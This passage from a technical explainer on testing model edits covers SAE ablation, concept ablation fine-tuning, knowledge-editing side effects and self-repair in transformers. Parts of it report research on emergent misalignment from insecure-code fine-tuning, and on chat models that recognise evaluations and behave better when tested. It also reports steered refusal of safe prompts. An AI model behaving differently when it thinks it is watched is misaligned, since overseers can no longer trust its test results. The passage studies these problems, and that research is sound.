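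The further training provides more evidence. Gender still predicted every label in the data for that step, so the classifier could have gone back to using any gender information that the ablation had missed. Instead, its agreement with gender fell from 54.0 to 52.0 per cent.

These results cover two professions and one kind of text. Marks and colleagues had also chosen gender as the unwanted signal, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features, although the method does not require this. Without the further training, SHIFT does not change the classifier's weights, so removing the ablation restores the original, biased classifier, as with Edits B and C in the scoring example.

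### Later versions of the test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT by letting a language model judge the features. They measured success as

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_ideal − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, the SHIFT experiment above scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that ablating SAE features also made biased classifiers more accurate on Gemma-2-2B, a model about thirty times larger than Pythia-70M, and on Amazon product reviews as well as biographies.

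*SAEBench* (2025) included this procedure in a standard set of tests for SAEs, under the name spurious correlation removal. Scores on this test can be much lower. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and the average was 0.174 with ten features ablated and 0.351 with 500. Marks and colleagues used a different model and removed hand-checked features from many places in the network, while the benchmark selects features automatically from one layer. Still, an editor evidently should not expect a score of 0.86 by default.

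Chanin also built artificial activations whose true features were known, and a perfect SAE for them. With ten features ablated, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the test to compare SAEs. This criticism doesn't affect the balanced accuracies in the table above, because they measure the classifier directly. It does weaken the inference that a successful ablation must have removed the true gender features and nothing else.

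### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

A chat model can receive any request, whereas a two-way classifier has only four kinds of case to check. Harmful behaviour in a chat model can also spread far beyond the training examples that produced it. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code that didn't point out the flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment.

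Several groups trace emergent misalignment to features for a malicious or deceitful character. In their account, a model learns these features from ordinary text, and harmful fine-tuning strengthens them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models. Steering single sparse autoencoder (SAE) features made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought the rate in misaligned models close to normal.

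Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes while the model is still learning. The editor first finds directions linked to the unwanted concept, either with an SAE or with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most. During fine-tuning, the editor then removes each such direction u, scaled to length 1, from the activations h:

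h′ = h − (h·u)u

The ablation removes whatever the weights write along u before later layers can read it. Training therefore can't reduce its error by strengthening the concept u represents, and the model has to learn the task some other way. The editor switches the ablation off before testing, so the finished model has to behave well without it. This is a stricter test than the one used for SHIFT. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method cut misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

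Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on Qwen2.5-32B, ablating a single direction, the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned responses. They fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and sampled 800 responses to eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. The ablation reduced the share of misaligned responses from 4.75 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Ablating a random direction of matched size left the rate at 4.4 per cent, so general disruption of the network does not explain the improvement. The model also kept most of the narrow habit that the data taught, writing insecure code in 8.0 per cent of cases, compared with 10.4 per cent when the random direction was ablated. Each condition had only one training run, and the comparison rests on about 13 misaligned responses with the ablation and 38 without it.

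Ablating a direction found in one failure may not fix another. Drake and Eberstadt took a model that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice and ablated the misalignment direction found in that same model, which lowered misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. Ablating the direction they had found using insecure code did not remove the behaviour. The two directions were only weakly similar, with a cosine of 0.27, where 1 means identical.

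They also found that misalignment increased when they steered a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the misaligned direction while training it on the bad medical advice. Averaged over three training runs, misalignment rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent, whereas steering in random directions kept it between 15.5 and 19.4 per cent. They attribute this to training compensating for the steering. Suppose the model fits the medical data best with a strength of 3 along the direction. If the experimenter subtracts 2 throughout training, the weights must supply 5 to reach 3, and the full 5 remains once the subtraction stops.

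Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction is not a general recipe. But their experiment subtracted a fixed amount, which is not the same as removing a direction, so it supports a narrower claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) emphasizes this difference. Projection sets the component along u to zero before it reaches later layers, however large the weights make it, so training does not reward making it larger. Drake and Eberstadt did test projection for medical advice, but only on a model that had already finished training, so their result does not show what projection during that training would do.

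A more basic limitation is that the editor must know which concept to look for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that emergent misalignment came as a surprise, so nobody could have labelled it beforehand. Its method needs no labels and reportedly removed all measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter coding model while retaining 98 per cent of the performance gained on the task. In a much smaller chat model, it reportedly reduced misalignment caused by fine-tuning on medical advice about fivefold. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also selects features automatically, but it does so by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, so someone must first produce an example of the failure.

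Changing the training data can also reduce misalignment, with less effort than an internal edit. When Drake and Eberstadt added text to the training examples that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, misalignment on the same questions fell from 4.75 per cent to zero out of 800 responses, though the true rate could still be about 0.4 per cent. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences, including steering the model with an "evil" direction during training. The best overall was mixing in ordinary training examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them.

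### Word vectors that lost a direction but kept the bias

Deleting a direction can also leave most of a bias in place. Before transformers, many language systems represented each word by one fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. These vectors reflected stereotypes, so "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he". One well-known method measured a word's bias by its position along a gender direction g, then removed the component along g from every word that should be neutral, using the same projection as concept ablation fine-tuning. After this, those words had no bias by that measure.

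Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked at how the words lay relative to each other instead. The similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product, which the projection changes to

a·b − (a·g)(b·g)

If two words each have a component of 0.2 along the gender direction g, removing it lowers their similarity by only 0.04. The edit therefore moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

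Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent. Another remedy, which trained new vectors with gender concentrated in one removable number, did worse on the classifier test because the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

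Some of this accuracy may come from ordinary meaning, because words for caring jobs would cluster even in a language without gender stereotypes. Even if gender can be recovered, a system may not use it. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a classifier for job applications could pick up the remaining gender cues, but they did not build one.

SHIFT passed a different test from the one Gonen and Goldberg used. The balanced set shows whether one classifier uses gender, while Gonen and Goldberg tested whether any classifier trained later could still use it. The balanced test is more relevant for a single finished classifier. But leftover gender information is a real risk in word vectors or a language model that other developers will build on, because later training may reward its use.

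### Toxic directions that training bypassed

Preference training offers a case in which the harmful machinery itself survived. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model that readily continues certain prompts with abuse. They write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = σ(x·k₁)v₁ + σ(x·k₂)v₂ + …

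Each neuron has a vector k, which determines what in the residual stream x activates it, and a vector v, which it writes to the stream when activated. The function σ stays near zero unless x lines up with k. (This k is not the key k of ROME.) Some of the v vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's output lowered the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic output.

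Lee and colleagues then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but all the model's weights, including the toxic v vectors, barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream out of the region where the toxic neurons activate.

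If this explanation is right, enlarging that region should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the k vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. The model's general ability to predict text did not suffer. In the terms used here, DPO had produced a mask. However, a user could not make a tenfold change to the weights by typing a prompt, so the experiment shows that the mechanism still works but not how often ordinary use would trigger it.

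It also shows a weakness in toxicity scores. The 1,199 test prompts were of the kind that had led the old model to produce toxic text, and on such prompts the scores don't distinguish a model that avoids activating its toxic neurons from one that no longer has any.

### When a model recognizes a test

A more capable model may behave well because it has detected that it is being evaluated, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Pythia-70M and GPT-2 medium are unlikely to do this, but current chat models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test.

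A model's ability to recognize tests could make an edit look better than it is. The edit might make the model more likely to classify a prompt as artificial, or it might work only on prompts the model already recognizes as tests. New test questions would not expose the problem if they also look like tests.

Developers have started to check for this by changing a model's internal representation of being in a test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on the subject. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model recognized evaluations more often as its later training went on, and that SAE features related to evaluations became more active. They also derived directions from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or as real. Steering along these directions made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made misaligned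 responses more frequent.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Suppressing the representations led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a modest effect on deception, slightly larger than in earlier models.

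Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, and the steering revealed this. Or the model may detect misuse partly by how contrived a request looks, in real use as well as in tests, and the steering removed that signal. A tester could compare the two explanations by applying the same steering to harmful requests from actual users. If the model then helped with more of them, that would support the second explanation, because there was no test to recognize.

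A small or absent effect is also hard to interpret because the model could still be treating the prompt as a test without saying so. According to thezvi, the steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned tests but had less influence on its unspoken recognition of them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later report, argues that Anthropic's methods still underestimate how often the model recognizes an evaluation.

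The same technique could test an edit. Suppose an edit lowers the rate of biased answers from 20 to 5 per cent. The tester suppresses test recognition in both the original and the edited model, then measures the rates again. If they are now 20 and 6 per cent, the edit probably does not depend on test recognition. If they are 20 and 18 per cent, most of the improvement depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. The tester would also need to steer both models in random directions with the same strength, because steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to test recognition.

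## What else did the edit change?

An edit can remove a fault in tests and in real use and still break something else. Edit C in the scoring example took a point from a well-qualified applicant whose score was never biased. In a language model, a tester can look for side effects in other facts about the same subject, facts about other subjects, the probability of each possible next word, general skills such as mathematics, and behaviors that nobody thought to list. An edited model can pass at one of these levels and fail at another, so testers still need narrow tests even when the model scores well on a broad one.

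### Nearby facts and reused words

After an edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still give the tower's correct height. It should also still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle, although their keys may overlap with the edited one. Researchers usually summarize these checks with a locality score, the share of test prompts on which the edited model's prediction matches the original model's.

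In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) report locality and an average over five general benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 CounterFact edits. UltraEdit is a weight-editing method, LocFT-BF fine-tunes a single matrix, and KLOD is their own variant of that fine-tuning.

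| Method | Edit success (%) | Locality (%) | General benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9 | 100 | 62.1 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

UltraEdit lowered the model's benchmark scores by little more than a point, but its locality score was only 6.4 per cent. Someone who ran only the benchmarks would have thought the edits were nearly harmless.

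An edit can also damage a model's predictions of the targeted words in other passages. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed what selected neurons add to the residual stream so that a model would stop reciting a memorized passage. They then tested the edits on other passages where the unedited OLMo-7B had correctly predicted the same words. With at most five changes per passage, the edits damaged 19.3 per cent of these predictions, while scores on general tasks moved by less than 0.4 points. A stronger setting, which suppressed the memorized passages more reliably, damaged 53.3 per cent.

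Those figures come from separate edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. When Hakimi and colleagues let edits accumulate in one copy, the damage grew abruptly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, started at 16.59. It had risen by an average of 1.30 after 50 edits and 52.88 after 100. The same 100 edits raised perplexity by 1.51 in one order and 107.65 in another. A good test result halfway through a series of edits is therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

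### Measuring a shift in probabilities

A locality score changes only when the model's prediction changes. Suppose that a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" 90 per cent of the time and "Milan" 10 per cent, and an edit to some other landmark shifts these to 60 and 40. The most likely answer is still Rome, so the locality score registers nothing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register the shift. For the original probabilities P and the edited probabilities Q of each next token x, it is

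KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

In the example, this gives

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q gives 0.311, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same order.

A tester can compute KL on any text without correct answers, so it is useful for finding changes that nobody thought to list. The tester can run both models on a large, varied sample, sort the passages by divergence and read those with the highest values. KL alone doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

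A large divergence is expected on the edited prompt, because the edit is meant to make the new answer more likely. Jeong and colleagues therefore also compute a non-target KL, which leaves out the new answer and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives "Seattle" 60 per cent, "Tacoma" 30 and the new answer, "Paris", 10, and the edited model gives them 10, 5 and 85. The full KL is 1.40, but the non-target KL is zero because Seattle is still twice as likely as Tacoma.

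If p is the original probability of the new answer, the full KL equals the part due to the new answer's gain plus (1 − p) times the non-target KL. For a deliberately false answer, p is usually close to zero, so the full KL is roughly the sum of that part and the non-target KL. After LocFT-BF's 3,000 edits, the full KL on the edited prompts was 15.9 and the non-target KL was 9.0, so more than half of the change was unintended. For KLOD the figures were 4.9 and 0.15. But KLOD's training penalizes non-target KL, so its higher locality score is better evidence than its low non-target KL that it does less damage.

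### Tests that resemble the edits

The locality prompts in an editing dataset are usually short factual questions, like the edits themselves. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that such prompts cannot detect a collapse in skills that these questions don't require.

AlphaEdit and MEMIT make the problem worse because they normally use Wikipedia text to collect the keys they protect. Suppose that keys had only three coordinates and that Wikipedia text used only the first two. AlphaEdit could then change what the matrix does with the third coordinate by any amount. An arithmetic key that lay along the third coordinate would get the full change, but no encyclopedic test question would reveal it, because those questions would use only the protected coordinates.

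Kwon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the source of the protected keys. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 35.2 per cent with keys from Wikipedia and 48.5 per cent with keys from the model's own pretraining mixture. On a test of everyday reasoning, the scores differed by only 0.2 points. Keys from text the model generated itself also worked well. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9 per cent on GSM8K with these keys and 10.9 per cent with keys from Wikipedia. The choice of protective text can therefore determine which skills survive, and a locality test drawn from similar text won't detect the loss of the others.

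### When a model stops telling good evidence from bad

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) gives an extreme example of damage that measures of edit success and locality can miss. Anand tested five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Edit success in those three was still 100 per cent, and locality looked normal.

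Anand's main result concerns a model that did not collapse. Many deployed models answer using retrieved documents, which may contradict facts stored in the model. Anand asked whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model handles such conflicts over facts that were not edited.

For each of 174 untouched facts, Anand took the answer that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives from memory and a competing answer, then put a passage before the question. The passage either agreed with the model's memory or asserted the competing answer. In the second case, it presented that answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or with unsupported authority. The score is

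M = ln P(competing answer) − ln P(remembered answer)

with both probabilities taken after the passage and the question. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, M is ln 3, or 1.1, and the model leans towards the competing answer. A score of −10 means that it holds firmly to its memory.

The average score is a poor summary of an edit's effects because increases and decreases cancel out. In a pilot, the average shifted by 2.70, while the standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56. The model had begun to treat different facts much more alike, so Anand compared the spread of the scores before and after editing.

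A smaller spread is not necessarily harmful. If every score halved, the model would still be most decisive about the same facts. Anand therefore also ranked the decisions from most to least decisive and calculated the error rate at every possible cutoff, such as the top 10 or 20 per cent. The area under the resulting curve, called AURC, stays the same if every score halves, but rises if the model makes more errors on the cases where it is most decisive.

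| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread, relative to no edit | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Conservatively tuned LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |

The spread figures come from passages that made a plain false claim. With the conservatively tuned LoRA, the spread fell by 36 per cent and the MMLU score did not change. MEMIT had a similar effect but slightly lowered the MMLU score. The typical score moved in opposite directions because LoRA made the model less likely to accept what a passage claimed, while MEMIT made it more likely to. Both methods made the model worse at judging which passages to believe.

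Any change to so many weights might disturb how a model weighs evidence, whatever the change was for. As a control, Anand added random noise to the same layers, scaled so that each layer changed by as much as it had under editing. The noise had almost no effect, so the size of the update cannot explain the result.

Noise might be an inefficient way to disturb a network, so Anand also increased it in five steps. At the highest level, perplexity reached 25.97, close to the LoRA model's, and MMLU fell to 37.25 per cent, but AURC still rose by only 0.088. The LoRA model therefore lost more of this ability than a model with far greater general damage.

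These controls don't rule out that any fine-tuning on short factual answers would do the same. Anand tested this for a more aggressive LoRA setting by training each edit towards another fact's answer. After 100 edits, this had narrowed the spread about as much as the real edits had, and Anand treats that setting's result as an artefact of fine-tuning. The list of tested models includes no such comparison for the conservative setting.

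The unchanged MMLU score is also weaker evidence than it looks, even though it matches to four digits. Anand acknowledges that perplexity tripled. The reported MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which is consistent with a sample of 400 questions. A sample of that size would give each score a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

The loss carried over to a practical task. Anand gave the models three retrieved documents per question, one correct, one outdated and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent before editing to 47.1 with the conservative LoRA and 45.4 with MEMIT. Ordinary searches would rarely return such an unreliable set, so the drop in normal use would probably be smaller. The effect also appeared in a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the rise in AURC ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits.

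### Which facts suffer

If an edit is more likely to damage some facts than others, a tester can check those first. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 verified facts, linking facts that share an entity. They used LoRA to insert false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, then retested the model on facts up to five links away that it had previously answered correctly.

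In all four models tested, facts with popular answers were more likely to turn wrong. An answer counts as popular if many other facts in the graph point to it. Confusion between similar names explains little of the damage, since the correlation between name similarity and new errors was only 0.05 across about 139,000 pairs of entities. Training that held the model's outputs steady on a few popular facts lowered the average error rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent. Using random facts instead lowered it to 74.7 per cent.

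The paper's title suggests that errors spread from fact to fact, which is less clear. Without protection, Qwen3.5-9B was wrong about 93.9 per cent of the facts one link away from an edit, and still wrong about 74.6 per cent of those five links away. In a separate test with 100 edits from CounterFact, it was wrong about 89.9 per cent of facts that shared no entity with the edits. Damage this widespread could also come from a general loss of ability to answer factual questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for a general collapse, but with only 50 unrelated questions.

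Side effects matter more when people act on a model's answers. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) turned published comparisons of cancer treatments into 6,196 factual updates. It applied the 283 most recent to five models in weekly batches, using twelve methods that included weight editing, further training and document retrieval. To check for side effects, it used locality questions, whose right answers should not change after an update. After an update on colon cancer, for example, a locality question would cover a different condition and clinical setting within the same group of cancers.

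MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially damaged these neighbouring facts and the models' general abilities. MEMIT also raised accuracy on the updates themselves by only 21 points, and AlphaEdit lowered it by 9. MEMIT looked much safer on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of changing facts from Wikidata, where its locality fell by only 1.9 points in two models. Testing it only on general facts would therefore not have revealed how much damage it would do in oncology.

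Other methods had different side effects. WISE left neighbouring facts mostly intact but lowered scores on tests of general competence by about 10 per cent. MEMOIR, which like WISE adds a memory to the model, gained 48 points on new updates but lost 32 of them as further updates arrived. Later edits should also leave earlier ones intact, but the usual locality questions don't check this.

### Side effects of steering

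Steering and clamping have side effects too, because every later layer receives the altered activations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested turning 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down, most of them related to social bias or politics. Accuracy on MMLU barely fell within a moderate range of strengths but dropped sharply outside it.

Even in the safe range, some features had unexpected effects, given their labels. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for a feature about immigration. Anthropic had labelled the features by the text that activates them, which need not match their effects when turned up. But two features for neutrality and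 multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a worse trade-off when they clamped one feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, to make the model refuse more harmful requests. The refusal rates below come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts.

| Strength of the feature | Refuses unsafe prompts (%) | Refuses safe prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
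|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Although some extra refusals of safe prompts were predictable, the drop in mathematics scores was not. Refusals can't have caused the drop, because the model never refused a benchmark question.

An overall score can hide such losses if the intervention also corrects other answers. *CorrSteer* (2025) therefore counts corrected and spoiled answers separately. On MMLU, one version of its method corrected an average of 697 of Gemma-2-2B's answers and spoiled 182. The accuracy score would show only a net gain of 515. About 21 per cent of the changed answers became wrong, half the share for fine-tuning, which changed 2,724 answers to reach similar accuracy. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses safe requests, the same version spoiled about as many answers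 as it corrected.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast side effects before any steering. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts and how many other features changed with it. Simple statistics, such as how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction, predicted both to some extent, but the best predictor differed between models. Choosing features by these forecasts improved both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the disturbance to other features without making the effect more consistent. An editor could use such forecasts to choose a feature, but would still have to measure the side effects after the edit.

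### Damage or consequence?

All these measures count change, but a repair should change some related behaviour. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that locate features, uses two scores to separate the wanted change from the rest. To test whether certain directions represent a city's country, a researcher copies the model's state along those directions from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris. The Cause score is the share of such trials in which the model now gives Japan, the copied value, as the country of Paris. The Iso score, short for isolation, measures whether other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

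*RAVEL* combines the Cause and Iso scores in a weighted average, which can mislead on its own. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. Copying the entire state for the city would give roughly the reverse. With equal weights, both interventions average about 0.5, although neither has isolated anything.

The Iso score also counts a correct consequence of the edit as an error. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but a perfect score requires the model to place Paris in Japan and keep it in Europe. That is reasonable when testing whether a model represents country and continent separately, though *RAVEL* notes that two attributes may not be fully separable. It would be the wrong standard for an edit meant to make a new fact true.

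An editor can reduce this ambiguity by writing down the expected changes before running the tests. If the Space Needle moves to Paris, its country should become France and its height should stay the same. Whether its architect should change is unclear, so a test should leave that question out. In the scoring example, Edit A should lower every favoured applicant's score by exactly two points and leave all other scores unchanged. Any other pattern would suggest damage, even if the total change were smaller.

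By this standard, Anand's result counts as damage. After 1,000 corrections to its memory, a model might reasonably rely more on documents, but the corrections don't justify more mistakes where it is most decisive.

When it is unclear whether a loss of accuracy is a side effect of the edit, a reference model without the fault can settle the question. When Marks and colleagues removed gender features from their classifier, it lost about seven points of accuracy on male professors and female nurses. A classifier trained on balanced data, which had no reason to rely on gender, did no better on the same people. The lost accuracy had come from using gender as a shortcut, so a successful repair should have removed it.

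## Is the old mechanism still in the model, and can it return?

An edit can work on new inputs, cause few side effects and still leave the old mechanism able to act. The bias in the scoring example would return if someone undid Edit B or C, but a large network can counteract an edit without anyone undoing it. When an editor deletes a component, other components may compensate within the same run, before the model produces a word. The behaviour can also return much later, if someone trains the edited model again or changes its weights in some other way.

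### Backup heads in GPT-2

An early case of compensation came from GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Ann and Tom left the shop, and Tom handed the keys to", where the next word should be "Ann". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) identified three attention heads, called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The paper measured success by the gap between the two names' logits, which are the raw scores a model computes for possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

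When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent, though they had expected it to collapse. Other heads were now writing the right name. They took the eight of these heads with the most direct influence, called them backup name movers, and checked what each had done before the knockout. Four had already behaved much like name movers. Two had attended to both names equally and copied both, and the last two had mostly copied the wrong name.

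Someone trying to stop GPT-2 from completing such sentences could therefore delete every head that seemed responsible and see almost no change. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout is not necessary for this compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in a seven-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the change affect all later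 layers.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. But ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect.

They also found that some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, this and the first response together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that logit.

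McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the answer's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

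Part of the effect comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor by about 2 per cent, so that the remaining contributions grow by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat that figure as only a rough indication.

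Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that had been opposing the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, deleting the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect on any one prompt, but they differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, and that some of it may only be an artifact of forcing the network into a state that no input would produce.

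### Opposition that was there before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They say that some components oppose others whenever the model runs, with a strength fixed by training, and that an ablation releases this opposition. An experimenter who examines the model only after the ablation would then mistake the release for repair.

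A plain deletion can't test this, because it shows the network in only two states. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually instead. They asked four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on one statement and an average of m over the pair, they set it to

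m + λ(a − m)

The dose λ is 1 in a normal run. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value belonging to the opposite statement. For each dose, they measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict, by swapping in that component's activation from the partner statement and recording the loss. Their claim is that this contribution E follows a straight line,

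E = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For true statements, the line for one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma is roughly −0.33 − 0.73λ. In a normal run the neuron therefore works against the right verdict by 1.06. At a dose of 0 the opposition is down to 0.33, and at −1 the neuron supports the verdict by 0.40. A component that stayed idle until the signal vanished and then switched on would give a flat line with a jump.

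Ahmad and colleagues chose components, most of them single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. The weights alone were also a fair predictor of which components would have steep slopes, which suggests that the coupling comes from the trained network and not from the experiment.

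They then returned to GPT-2 and dosed two of the name movers. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven compensated for the change. The steepest slope, −0.89, came from a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. That slope is nearly three times the combined slope of the five certified backup heads, so most of the compensation came from this head suppressing the prediction less.

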